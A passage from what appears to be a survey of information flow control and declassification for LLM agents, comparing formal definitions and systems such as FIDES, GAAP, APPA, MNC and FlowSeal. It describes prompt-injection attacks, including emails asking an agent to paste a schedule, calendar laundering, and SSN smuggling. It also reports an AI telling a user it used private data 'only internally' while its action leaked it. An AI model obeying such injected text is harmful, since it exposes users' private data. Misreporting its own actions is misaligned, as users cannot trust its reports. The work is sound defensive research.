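| Always says "I'll get back to you" | Yes | The reply never changes |
| Names the last free proposed slot | No | If slot 2 is free, e is 2 whether or not slot 7 is free, but the reply changes |
| Offers slot 3 if it is free and the proposed slots are all busy | No | e is "none" whether or not slot 3 is free |
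| Names slot 5 and explains why slot 2 is busy | No | e is 5 whatever the reason |

The policy limits what the agent may reveal but doesn't require a useful answer, so it permits the agent that always postpones. It rejects an agent that picks at random among the free proposed slots. If only slot 2 is free, that agent always says "2", but if slot 5 is free as well, it sometimes says "5", although e is 2 in both cases. Random choice reveals less on average than naming the first free slot, but it can reveal a fact that isn't on the list. A user who prefers random choice could list the status of each proposed slot, which would let the agent reveal up to 3 bits.

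Delimited release evaluates the declassified expressions on the initial data, which prevents an attack called laundering. Suppose a program may publish the average of two salaries. If an attacker first overwrites both salaries with one employee's salary, the published average reveals that salary. Delimited release rejects this program because swapping initial salaries of 40,000 and 60,000 changes the published number from 40,000 to 60,000, even though the original average is 50,000 both times.

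An agent that can edit the calendar could do the same. It might mark slot 2 as busy if confidential board minutes mention a merger, then call the approved function to find the first free slot. The function would work correctly, but the answer the organizer receives would depend on whether the minutes mention a merger.

Sabelfeld and Myers's checker prevents laundering by rejecting any program that changes a variable before releasing an expression that uses it. This is too strict for an assistant that books one meeting and then answers another request. Banerjee and colleagues suggest dividing use into sessions and applying the policy to the data as it stood when each session began, though they leave the details to future work. Each meeting request could be a session, and the agent could answer from a copy of the calendar that it can't edit.

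Delimited release has two other limits. It treats every listed expression as released, so a policy can't allow the agent to reveal either the time or the place but not both. It also doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. If the policy lists a scrambled version of the calendar that someone could in principle unscramble, the definition also permits the agent to send the calendar itself.

### Four sanity checks

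Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for testing any definition of safe release.

Semantic consistency means that replacing a part that releases nothing with an equivalent part can't change whether a program is secure. If a developer swaps a calendar tool for a faster one that behaves identically, the agent's releases should be as safe as before. A definition fails this test if it counts a program as secure only when the program passes an automatic label check. A typical checker rejects a program that changes a public variable if a secret number is greater than itself, even though this condition is never true, so the program is equivalent to one that does nothing.

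Under conservativity, a program with no declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. An agent with no permitted releases should therefore keep its public behavior independent of private data. Explicit secrecy violates conservativity because, even when nobody has approved a release, it allows an agent to reply to recruiters if its user is looking for a job and ignore them otherwise.

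Monotonicity of release requires that marking one more release never make a secure program insecure. A definition can violate this requirement if it assumes that the observer sees the marks. Suppose an agent sends everyone the same greeting but puts it through the release procedure only when a salary is above 100,000. The greeting reveals nothing, but a visible "approved for release" stamp on it would reveal whether the salary is above 100,000. Developers should either hide such stamps from recipients or treat them as public actions.

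Non-occlusion means that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate it with a deliberately naive definition, under which a program is secure if any two runs that start from low-equivalent situations either look alike or include a declassification in at least one of them. This definition passes the other three tests. But under it, an agent could send one approved meeting time and then the user's whole inbox, and still count as secure. An approved release in a log therefore doesn't show whether the agent's other messages were safe.

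Delimited release fails non-occlusion in one case. Its list of permitted expressions includes every expression declassified anywhere in the program, so a declassification in a branch that never runs can make a leak elsewhere count as permitted. Keeping this list separate from the agent's code would make such an entry easier to notice.

Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, used the principles to test their own definitions for programs with several threads. They found that non-occlusion can't be formally proved, because a proof would need an independent definition of a leak to compare against. They also found that monotonicity can conflict with compositionality, the property that secure parts always form a secure whole. One of their two "what" definitions is compositional but not monotonic, and the other is the reverse.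 This conflict could also affect developers who want to check each agent in a team separately. Sabelfeld and Sands don't require every definition to satisfy all four principles, but they treat a failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability.

### Why one dimension is not enough

A "what" policy can fail when used alone. The credit-card policy limits a shop to four digits per purchase, but an attacker who can choose the digits can learn a 16-digit number from four purchases without violating the policy.

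A shop can fix this by always revealing the last four digits, or by letting only its own software choose which digits to reveal. A meeting organizer, however, has to be able to choose the slots, and can collect the whole calendar by asking about one slot at a time, even though every reply satisfies the "what" entry. The policy therefore also needs a limit under "when" on how many requests the agent answers, or a privacy budget that covers all of them.

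The other dimensions are also insufficient on their own. A policy that restricts only who may influence a release would allow an agent to attach the full calendar to every reply, as long as no outsider caused it. A policy that restricts only where releases happen would allow the approved function to send anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* describes an attack that such a policy typically misses. The attacker gives a login program some other secret in place of the stored password and then enters a guess. The program's answer, which it is allowed to release, reveals whether the guess matches that secret.

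Mantel and Reinhard observe that each existing approach mainly controls one dimension of declassification and controls the rest inadequately. Askarov and Sabelfeld likewise warn in *Gradual Release* that any aspects of a release left uncontrolled are open to attack.

### Robust declassification

Robust declassification addresses the "who" dimension. It requires that an attacker be unable to influence whether a system releases information or which information it releases. A passive attacker only watches, while an active one also changes whatever data or code it can reach. Write Pub(d, a) for what the attacker sees when the system starts in situation d and the attacker does a. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the condition of Myers and colleagues is

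**for all d₁ and d₂, and all attacks a and a′: if Pub(d₁, a) = Pub(d₂, a), then Pub(d₁, a′) = Pub(d₂, a′).**

If one attack can't distinguish two secrets, no other attack may distinguish them. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that violates this requirement. It publishes u × s, where s is secret and u is a number the attacker can change. If u starts at zero, a passive attacker sees zero whatever s is, but an active attacker can set u to 1 and read s.

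An organizer's email can serve as u. Suppose it proposes three slots and adds, "Please also paste in this week's schedule." An agent that obeys has let the organizer decide what it releases. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains that agents can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions planted in the material they read. Untrusted text can also sway an agent without giving a command. For example, the email might falsely say the user has already agreed to share the schedule.

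Safe release therefore depends on integrity as well as confidentiality. Myers and colleagues' checker allows a declassification only if untrusted data has influenced neither the information being released nor the decision to release it. For an agent, this means that no outsider can have influenced the calendar entries or the step that sends the reply. This is hard to meet in the basic agent loop, because once the model has read the organizer's email, label creep makes any decision to release data untrusted.

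If a program is robust, reviewers need to examine only what it releases when the attacker does nothing. They still have to judge whether that release is acceptable.

### Letting the organizer choose the slots

Strict robustness would also forbid the ordinary meeting reply. If two calendars agree on slot 2 but differ on slot 5, an organizer who proposes only slot 2 gets the same answer from both, while one who proposes only slot 5 gets different answers. The organizer's choice of slot therefore influences what the agent releases, as the task requires.

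Myers and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an untrusted customer chooses which of two pieces of confidential information to buy, and the seller doesn't mind which. They solve this by endorsing the choice, and they call the resulting condition qualified robustness. It tests the program as if the endorsed value could be anything. The attacker's control over that value therefore no longer counts as a violation, but any other influence on the release still does.

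For the meeting reply, trusted code could extract a list of slot numbers from the email and endorse only that list. The organizer could change "2, 5, 7" to "1, 3, 8", but the request for the week's schedule would have no effect. The design in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* similarly permits narrow values such as a time interval in a standard format, but treats free-form explanations as untrusted data.

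An attacker can exploit endorsement by influencing what the agent endorses. Sabelfeld and Sands suggested a matching condition, robust endorsement, under which untrusted data must not affect the decision to endorse. Garby and colleagues apply the idea to agents that run code written by a model. If the agent endorses hostile text and uses it to generate code, that code could endorse more hostile data. To prevent this, they forbid generated code from containing endorsements and stop the program if it tries to endorse a value that already depends on an endorsed one. They haven't yet defined robust endorsement exactly in terms of what the agent does.

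### Transparent endorsement

An endorsed value can also contain information that its supplier could not read. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) shows how this can let an attacker log in without knowing the password. In its example, a login program endorses a guess from an untrusted user, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the result. The label on the guess allows it to contain secret data, so malicious code can submit the stored password as the guess. Earlier checkers for robust declassification accept this program.

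The paper's other main example is a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the labels let him submit "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price.

Cecchetti and colleagues call an endorsement transparent if the people who supplied the information could have read all of it. Giving Bob's bid a label that Bob is cleared to read fixes the auction. Data from Alice's secret bid then can't flow into his, so he has to choose a number without using hers. The original label restricted readers more tightly but made the auction less secure.

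A meeting organizer could try the same trick by asking, "Are you free just before your confidential interview?" If the interview is in slot 6, a model that reads both the email and the calendar might turn the question into a proposal for slot 5. If the agent endorses that proposal and replies "5", the organizer learns when the interview is. The reply appears to follow the rule about the first free proposed slot, but the organizer never proposed slot 5. Transparent endorsement prevents this by requiring the agent to extract the slot numbers from the email alone.

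### Nonmalleable information flow

Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption method is malleable if someone can, without reading an encrypted message, turn it into another whose meaning is related.

Cecchetti and colleagues' definition of nonmalleable information flow compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks, whereas noninterference compares two. To test an agent for this property, a developer would need to vary the organizer's email as well as the user's calendar.

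Kanniwadi and Myers restate these conditions in terms of how much of an attacker's power makes a difference. They call what Bob does "mauling", which means changing data based on other data that he may be unable to read. A program satisfies a condition if, for every attacker, some attacker with only the limited powers below could produce the same results and learn as much.

| Condition | What the limited attacker may do |
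|---|---|
| Noninterference | Neither read nor change the program's data |
| Robust declassification | Read public data, but change nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | Supply values of its own, but read nothing |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Read public data and supply values of its own, but not maul |

This version avoids a flaw in the 2017 definition, which counts each endorsement as an event even if it has no effect. If the faulty auction always returned zero, Bob's trick would gain him nothing, but the 2017 definition would still reject the program.

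Kanniwadi and Myers also designed a checker for programs that contain declassifications and endorsements. They prove that reviewers of any program it accepts need to consider only what an attacker could do at those points. Their machine-checked proofs cover a small programming language that does not include a language model.

Cecchetti and colleagues' language has a further rule with a direct consequence for agents. Data that is both secret from an attacker and open to that attacker's influence can be neither declassified nor endorsed. Anything a model writes after reading both the private calendar and the organizer's email falls into this category. An agent that followed the rule would have to work in the same order as their corrected login program:

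1. Extract the proposed slots from the email, without access to the calendar, and endorse them.
2. Have trusted code find the first of those slots that is free.
3. Declassify that result and send it to the organizer.

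## How do current agent systems release private information?

Someone must authorize the last of those steps, declassifying a result and sending it. In current agent systems, this may be the user, a reviewer, an application's developer, the data's owner or a security policy's author. An authorization may cover a single message or every fact in a file.

### Short answers in FIDES

FIDES can allow a release because it contains very little information. Its planner can query the quarantined model about hidden data and restrict the answer to a set format, such as a Boolean (true or false) or one item from a list. Constrained decoding, which prevents a language model from producing text outside a given format, enforces this restriction.

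Costa and colleagues add the type of each value to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

**bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.**

Here ⊑ means "carries no more information than", and an enum is a choice from a fixed list. A policy can then let a tool accept Booleans from a source even if it blocks free text from that source.

Their worked example is the request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one:

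1. The agent reads the emails, and the software stores them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and requires a Boolean.
3. The planner opens the answer and learns only "true" or "false".
4. If the answer is "true", the quarantined model extracts the details of the event into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

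The Boolean comes from untrusted emails, so the planner is no longer acting only on trusted inputs. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that allows this because a single Boolean is unlikely to carry an attack. That exception is an endorsement, but Booleans can also be used to declassify private information. If Marco asks whether sales beat the forecast, the quarantined model could read Priya's email and return a Boolean, and a policy could let private Booleans go to Marco.

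A Boolean divides the private situations into at most two groups, so it reveals at most 1 bit, and it reveals the full bit when both groups are equally likely. A choice from three items reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. These limits hold even if the quarantined model answers at random or follows instructions in hostile text, because no output can reveal more information than its entropy.

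However, the limit applies to each value separately. Joining bool with bool gives bool, so the label doesn't record how many Booleans have left the system. An outsider could therefore collect a whole calendar one slot at a time. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also check the history of an agent's actions, which would allow a limit on the number of answers.

Like any limit on quantity alone, the type does not restrict which bit is released. The releases in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* are narrower because each is valid for only one field of one destination.

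FIDES's typed outputs depend on correct labels, on the software that enforces the output format, and on the policy author's judgment about which Booleans are harmless. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover a private Boolean that a policy lets through, because releasing it is an explicit flow. There is also no test evidence for typed outputs, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks. They left it out because most of the tasks didn't need it.

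### User permissions in GAAP

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which lets the user decide what private information to release. The user allows or denies each combination of a data item and an outside party, such as their date of birth and a particular airline. GAAP stores the answer and prompts the user only for new combinations. The company that runs the language model also counts as an outside party.

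The agent has to write a program for each task. GAAP analyzes the program to find out which data can reach which tool calls, and checks the user's permissions before each call. In one example, a user wants to send a finished report to their manager:

1. The program gets the user's name and the manager's address from a private store that GAAP maintains.
2. It reads the report from a file.
3. It asks a separate model whether the report still needs work and receives a Boolean. GAAP first checks that the user lets this model see the report.
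4. If the report is finished, the program puts it in an email to the manager. GAAP looks for a permission that covers the report and this recipient, and asks the user if it finds none.
5. If the report is unfinished, the program passes it to the main model, which writes another program to continue the task. This step also needs the user's permission.

A GAAP permission specifies the source of the information, not the message. Anything derived from a data item counts as that item, so if Alex allowed Priya's email to go to Marco, the permission would cover the answer "yes", the sales figures and everything else in the email. Alex could allow it "just once", but that limits only how long the permission lasts.

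GAAP can describe a source more precisely when it has annotations, which are trusted descriptions of what each tool does. With them, it can ask whether to send the contents of `feedback.txt` to one address, when it might otherwise ask whether to share the entire file system with everyone the agent can email.

GAAP also logs what each outside party has received, in case that party later returns the data. In one test, the user had allowed a file called `secret_info.txt` to go into a remote database. When the agent later tried to email results from that database, GAAP asked for permission to share `secret_info.txt` with the recipient. A system that tracked only the current task would not have linked the results to the file.

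Stanley and colleagues assume that an attacker may control everything the model writes. They guarantee that this attacker learns no private data beyond what the user has authorized. The guarantee depends on GAAP's own software, its program analysis, the annotations and the user's answers. It doesn't cover private data typed directly into a request, or the timing and order of requests.

This guarantee is harder to provide for implicit flows. In the report example, a Boolean derived from the report decides whether the email is sent. The analysis that Stanley and colleagues describe traces private data into the arguments of tool calls. A program that sent the fixed message "Good morning" only when the report was unfinished would put no private data in an argument, so an analysis limited to arguments would allow the message.

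In tests with GPT-5 on 20 tasks, none of three kinds of attack succeeded against GAAP. In one attack, the agent was instructed to put the user's Social Security number wherever a phone number belonged. This attack applied to only two tasks, but it got past both of the model-based defenses used for comparison, apparently because the number looked harmless in an email. GAAP caught it because it tracks where a value came from rather than what it looks like.

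On tasks without attacks, GAAP completed 76.0% and an unprotected agent completed 81.0%. GAAP needed 55 permissions, which it grouped into 39 interactions with the user. It needed 85 permissions when the researchers erased the stored ones after each task. The experiment didn't test how well people would answer these requests.

### Approval of one exact call in APPA

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) describes a system in which an approval can cover a single call. When a label check blocks a call, APPA lists the remedies that the organization running it has registered in advance. Three of them change what may leave or how the system labels it.

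A ruling approves one exact call, with the recipient and text already filled in. The authority that issues it may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and can approve only what its mandate allows. A sanitizer is trusted code that cleans data, for instance by removing personal details, and gives the cleaned version a less restrictive label. A cast assigns a label to data from a tool that nobody has labeled, up to a ceiling set in advance.

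In one test task, the agent has to find the name of Alice Chen's onboarding buddy in her personnel file and email it to an onboarding address without any other personal information. The file's label doesn't allow its contents to go to that address. A sanitizer called `pii-redactor` removes the protected details, and the redacted text gets a less restrictive label that lets the agent send the name. If the redactor missed Alice's salary, the salary would get that label too, and APPA would not stop the agent from sending it.

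In another example, an agent reads a customer's support ticket that only internal staff may see, and then has to email someone outside that group. APPA prepares the exact email, obtains a ruling from the authority approving it, and sends it in one step, so that nobody can change the recipient or text in between. The ticket keeps its label, and a second email, even to the same person, needs a new ruling. *Agent libOS* uses the same kind of single-use release.

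The check has to come before the call, because some tools read and send data in one action. One tool in the tests, `share_legal_packet`, reads a confidential document and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that considered only what the agent had already read would allow the call and detect the confidential document only after the email was sent. Before allowing or blocking a call, APPA adds the label that the tool is expected to contribute.

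APPA can also have a temporary copy of the agent read restricted data and return only a Boolean, a bounded number or a choice from a list. But Kravchenko and colleagues write that checking the answer's format "declassifies nothing". Whoever configures the system must decide separately whether more people may read the answer.

A proof in the APPA paper shows that whenever APPA sends a message to someone the message's label excludes, the call has used up a ruling made for that call alone. A model under an attacker's control can't forge a ruling or extend an authority's mandate. According to the paper, this guarantee is not noninterference. The proof assumes that tool descriptions are accurate and that sanitizers and casts are correct. It doesn't cover whether an authority should have approved a given message.

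Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models, but APPA's protections were fully active in only 1,320 of them, and the rest tested alternative or weakened configurations. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected episodes, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the prompt and the benchmark. All completion rates of 87% or higher came from 20 office tasks that the researchers wrote to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of security tests, the highest rate was 76.7%. The protected episodes repeat 44 task designs, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would.

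In another experiment, APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the office tasks when it could use its remedies, which are plans for getting past a block, and 35% when it couldn't. No attack succeeded in either case. Some remedies release nothing, such as recording a required legal check before sending a contract, so the difference doesn't measure the value of declassification alone.

### Typed disclosures in MNC

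A ruling in APPA controls whether a message goes out, but a recipient may pass it on. Xu and colleagues attach conditions to the released information itself. In their system, MNC, each disclosure comes with a contract that has six entries:

| Entry | In the scheduling example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scheduling a meeting |
| Recipient | The agent that coordinates the meeting |
| Allowed fields | Whether a slot works, and the slot selected |
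| Lifetime | One turn of the conversation |
| Permitted onward destinations | None |
| May be stored in memory | No |

The application, not the receiving agent, issues the contract and generates a list of possible disclosures. For a meeting, these might be a full explanation of when and why the user is busy, a redacted summary, a statement that a slot works, and one selected slot. MNC removes any candidate that breaks the contract or doesn't give the coordinator enough information to continue, then sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. Here the full explanation contains fields the contract doesn't allow, so MNC removes it, and the coordinator might receive only the selected slot.

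Software checks every attempt to forward, log, store or retrieve the disclosure. Anything derived from the disclosure may have tighter conditions but not looser ones.

This procedure resembles the search for a minimum release, but MNC finds the least risky sufficient disclosure only among those on the application's list. If the developer forgot to include "one selected slot", MNC would choose something more revealing and still treat it as the minimum.

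A version with a budget also takes earlier disclosures into account. It charges each new one for the increase in estimated risk:

**charge = max(0, risk after the disclosure − risk before it).**

MNC rejects a disclosure if its charge is too high by itself or would take the total over the budget. The charge comes from a model of risk, so a budget of 0.5 doesn't limit the disclosures to half a bit of information. If no candidate disclosure is acceptable, MNC can decline, ask the user or pass the private calculation to a trusted broker, a separate component that returns only an approved result.

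Xu and colleagues tested MNC on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private information work together. They ran every scenario with each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 600 trajectories per policy. Five automated attackers tried to infer a private fact, first from the public output alone and then from both the output and the agents' internal messages. Excess attacker accuracy is the largest increase in accuracy that any attacker got from the internal messages.

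| Policy | Task success | Excess attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| Rewriting messages to remove private content | 0.325 | 0.063 |
| Sending only a short receipt | 0.528 | 0.035 |
| MNC, core version | 0.567 | 0.035 |
| MNC with a budget | 0.473 | 0.026 |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 0.378 | 0.017 |

A receipt reports a result without the reasons for it. Sending only receipts reduced the attackers' advantage as much as the core version of MNC did, so most of the privacy gain came from the short format rather than the contracts. The measure also leaves out whatever the public output reveals, so an agent could publish a user's diagnosis in its final answer and still have an excess of zero.

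The benefit of the contracts came after delivery. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept the wording of disclosures fixed and tried to forward, log or store them against the rules. When only the text had been cleaned, 99.9% of these attempts succeeded. Under MNC, 0.4% did, and 99.6% of legitimate messages still arrived. A simpler monitor without MNC's method of choosing disclosures let through 0.8%, so most of the reduction came from having a monitor at all.

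Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased task success from 0.421 to 0.567 and leakage, measured as excess attacker accuracy, from 0.012 to 0.048. Doubling the budget again increased leakage to 0.062 without improving success. At the researchers' preferred budget of 0.5, success was 0.548. This is higher than the success rate for MNC with a budget in the main comparison, so figures from the two experiments shouldn't be combined.

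Because a short receipt isn't always enough, Xu and colleagues built 400 tasks in which the recipient may need evidence drawn from private data. Raw sharing succeeded on 86.5% of the tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. The core version succeeded on 68.4% and exposed forbidden information in 4.2%. Adding the budget and the broker raised success to 80.4% and reduced exposure to 1.6%.

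The broker handled 41.6% of those cases. It can read the private data, so it must be trusted with all of it, and its answers still depend on that data. MNC also relies on the application to write correct contracts, list good candidates, judge what a recipient needs and estimate risk. Every message must pass through MNC's checks. Xu and colleagues present their results as measurements on particular benchmarks, not as a general privacy guarantee, and a stronger attacker might infer more.

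### A separate model as checker

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent shouldn't judge its own disclosures, because an outsider can influence the conversation in which it makes that judgment. The paper's system, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that sends or shares something. If the recipient is neither trusted nor banned, a separate language model receives the relevant private records and the proposed message, but not the agent's conversation, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

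Shim and colleagues call this step declassification, but it doesn't authorize the release of private information. The model is supposed to answer "SAFE" only if the message doesn't derive from any protected record, and it must block a message that confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarizes such a record. When it works correctly, the check removes false blocks. It would let Alex's agent tell Marco that it can't discuss the figures, but would stop the agent from answering "yes" or "no".

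Real releases take another route, through the consent of the person the data belongs to. In one of their scenarios, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, contacts the agent:

1. Emily asks for general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent. If the agent's advice doesn't draw on the diagnosis, the checker clears it.
2. Emily asks for the diagnosis itself. The checker blocks any reply that contains it or hints at it.
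3. The agent can then submit a request that names the record, the recipient, the purpose and the channel.
4. If Mark consents, the agent may send the approved text to Emily. If Mark refuses or doesn't answer, it may not.

FlowSeal also has a tool called `Declassify`, which returns a cleaned version of a blocked message. But it removes all the protected information, so it doesn't help when the recipient needs some of it.

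Shim and colleagues prove that no message derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". The hardest part is recognizing every message derived from private data, and this depends on a language model that can make mistakes. The theorem also requires correct ownership labels and tools that work as intended. The researchers trust the agent and leave prompt injection to other defenses, while GAAP's guarantee covers the case where an attacker controls the model.

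Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the sensitive items. In one series of attacks it leaked 0.5%, and this rose to 24.9% when the researchers replaced its checker with a rule that always answered "SAFE". Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. But none of those tasks involved a request for sensitive information, so the result shows only that FlowSeal seldom blocks messages that need no release.

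In a separate experiment, the requests were legitimate and the data owner was ready to consent. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the authorized information, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four prompt-based defenses. Its agents asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, while agents using the other defenses asked about once per run. A system with a sound release procedure can therefore still fail because its agent doesn't use it.

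### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature for Python. The documentation describes no dedicated step for declassifying information. The closest feature lets a person override a blocked call.

The framework's labels have three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. The developer sets the highest level that each outgoing tool accepts. Suppose an agent that sorts bug reports reads a private file and then tries to quote it in a public comment. The comment tool accepts only public information, so the framework blocks the call by default. If the developer has turned on approvals, a person sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block, and can let the call through. The framework logs the decision.

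This resembles a ruling in APPA, but the person deciding gets less help. The documentation doesn't describe a mandate that limits what they may approve, or a way to release only part of a message. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and plans to explain better to users why they are being asked.

A developer can build a narrower release, because the framework accepts the labels that a tool attaches to its own results. The trusted code that the meeting reply needs could be a tool that reads a private calendar, finds the first free slot among those an organizer proposed, and labels only that slot public. But a deliberate release and a labeling mistake would produce the same label, so reviewers would have to read the tool's code to tell them apart. The agent must also avoid reading other private data before it replies, because label creep would then block the reply.

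Missing labels can also expose private information. By default, the framework treats the output of an unlabeled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as the secure choice, which is true of the untrusted label but not of the public one. If a developer forgot to label a payroll tool, the confidentiality check would treat salaries as public, although the untrusted label might still stop some calls.

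### Whose permission, and for how much?

Suppose Alex wants Marco to learn only whether sales beat the forecast. Each system could release that answer, but most of the permissions involved would also allow the release of other information.

| System | What would let "yes" reach Marco | What else this would permit |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with typed outputs | A policy that lets private Booleans go to Marco | Other yes-or-no answers with the same label |
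| GAAP | Alex's permission to share Priya's email with Marco | Everything else in the email, now and later unless Alex allows it only once |
| APPA | A ruling on the exact message | Nothing |
| MNC | A contract with a yes-or-no field for Marco | Further use of that field until the contract expires |
| FlowSeal | Priya's consent to share the email with Marco | Other information from the email |
| Agent Framework | A person's approval of the blocked call | Nothing |

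FlowSeal's entry could be broader still. Its formal definition applies consent only to the records in question, but also moves the recipient into a group the agent may always write to. Developers would have to make sure that consent to share one email didn't also let the agent send that recipient all the others.

The systems also differ in who makes this decision. GAAP asks Alex, who may have no right to share Priya's figures. FlowSeal can treat an email's sender as the owner of its contents, so it would ask Priya. But Priya may not have that right either if the figures belong to the company. APPA can require approval from more than one authority, so a company could require it from both Priya and its finance department.

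Someone or something has to make each narrow approval. If Marco asks the same question every quarter, APPA needs a new ruling every time, while GAAP can reuse Alex's permission for the same source. A company could avoid the repeated work by making a fixed rule the authority in APPA, but whoever writes the rule would then have to decide in advance which answers Marco may receive, and when.

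## Should strict noninterference remain the default for agents?

A fixed rule for Marco's quarterly question covers only that question, so the system still needs a default for every release nobody has considered. With noninterference as the default, private data may not affect anything an uncleared outsider sees until someone with authority permits it. Some researchers want to keep that default and list the exceptions. Others accept a weaker rule because it lets agents do more, and still others would judge each flow of information by whether it suits its setting.

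### Keeping noninterference and listing the exceptions

The main argument for a strict default is that it lets a reviewer determine what an agent may disclose. If the system enforces noninterference except for a list of permitted releases, the reviewer only has to read the list. Under a weaker rule, the reviewer must also consider what outsiders could infer from the agent's choices, which no list records.

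Garby and colleagues support this position with a proof that endorsement leaves secrecy intact. The same reasoning shows that a declassification command, which relaxes secrecy, preserves the guarantee about untrusted data. A developer can therefore make one kind of exception without weakening the other guarantee.

A strict default also makes mistakes less harmful. GAAP, a system by Stanley and colleagues, does not enforce full noninterference, but it follows the same principle by treating the output of every outside tool as private until the user permits its release. If a developer forgets to describe a tool, the user may get a broader permission request than necessary. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabeled output as public, so the same mistake there can cause a leak.

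Evidence from browser agents supports covering implicit flows too. In one test by Shahriar and colleagues, Claude had access to its user's subscription type and opened a website's guide to the Premium plan. It then told the user that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open." The website's log recorded the request for the Premium guide, which revealed the subscription. A rule that blocks only copied data would allow that click.

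The objection to a strict default is that ordinary work needs many exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends information flow control but warns that conservative restrictions can stop agents from finishing tasks that legitimately release sensitive data. It treats declassification as the established way to permit such tasks. A strict default is therefore practical only if the process for granting exceptions is practical too.

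### Accepting a weaker rule

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, which forbids copying private data to outsiders but allows leaks through an agent's decisions. They argue that explicit secrecy, combined with rules about which actions an agent may take, is enough to stop most practical prompt injection attacks. An attacker who wants a confidential email usually wants its text, which has to be sent in a tool call's arguments. With policy checks on, no attack in their tests succeeded against any planner.

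*Agent libOS* also gives up noninterference, in this case so that an agent can run for a long time and change course as it reads new material. Its design checks permissions and labels wherever the agent calls an outside service or a basic system function, but does not require a plan made in advance from trusted data. Untrusted data may therefore redirect the agent, and the paper does not claim to prevent this.

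Both designs offer protection that developers can build today around an ordinary language model, but neither sets a limit on how much an outsider can learn from the agent's decisions. An organization that adopts either design accepts those leaks without knowing how large they are. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much useful work strict noninterference would prevent.

### Judging a flow by its setting

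The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that every social setting has norms about who may pass which information about whom, to whom and on what terms. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to share that information with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

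On this view, noninterference is the wrong test, because it forbids both the message to the specialist and the message to the employer unless someone has made an exception. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that makes a lunch reservation. The assistant should use its user's free times and favorite restaurants but not mention the user's other appointments. Strict noninterference forbids disclosing the chosen time as well as the appointments.

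Microsoft's PrivacyChecker applies the theory through a prompt that has the model identify the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of each flow, then decide whether to allow it. PrivacyChecker reduced leakage on the PrivacyLens benchmark from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o. In a more realistic version with OpenAI's o3 and three live tools, leakage fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

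Training can also teach a model these judgments. Microsoft's researchers rewarded models for completing tasks with appropriate information and penalized them for inappropriate disclosures. Mistral-7B's leakage fell from 47.9% to 31.1%, and its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.84, whereas prompting the model to reason about disclosure made it less helpful. But Llama-3.1-8B's leakage barely changed, going from 18.2% to 18.5%.

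A model that judges the setting can get it wrong, and outsiders supply much of what it reads. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that helps with a decision from authority to make it. An agent can look up an approved recipient's address in a trusted directory, but merely reading a retrieved document does not authorize another recipient. *Agent libOS* follows a similar principle, under which a model's judgment of meaning may block a release or send it to a person but may never be the reason for allowing one.

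Contextual integrity and a strict default are compatible if someone writes the norms down. A company rule that lets meeting organizers learn which slots are free is one such norm, which software can enforce as a standing declassification. Xu and colleagues likewise present MNC's disclosure contracts as an addition to access control and information flow control. The two approaches differ only when nobody has written a norm. The strict default then blocks the flow, while a system that relies on a model's sense of context lets the model decide.

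### What policy checks cost in AgentDojo

The best-known figures on how strict noninterference affects task completion come from Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the share of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks that are data dependent, meaning that the right calls or reply vary with the data.

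| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
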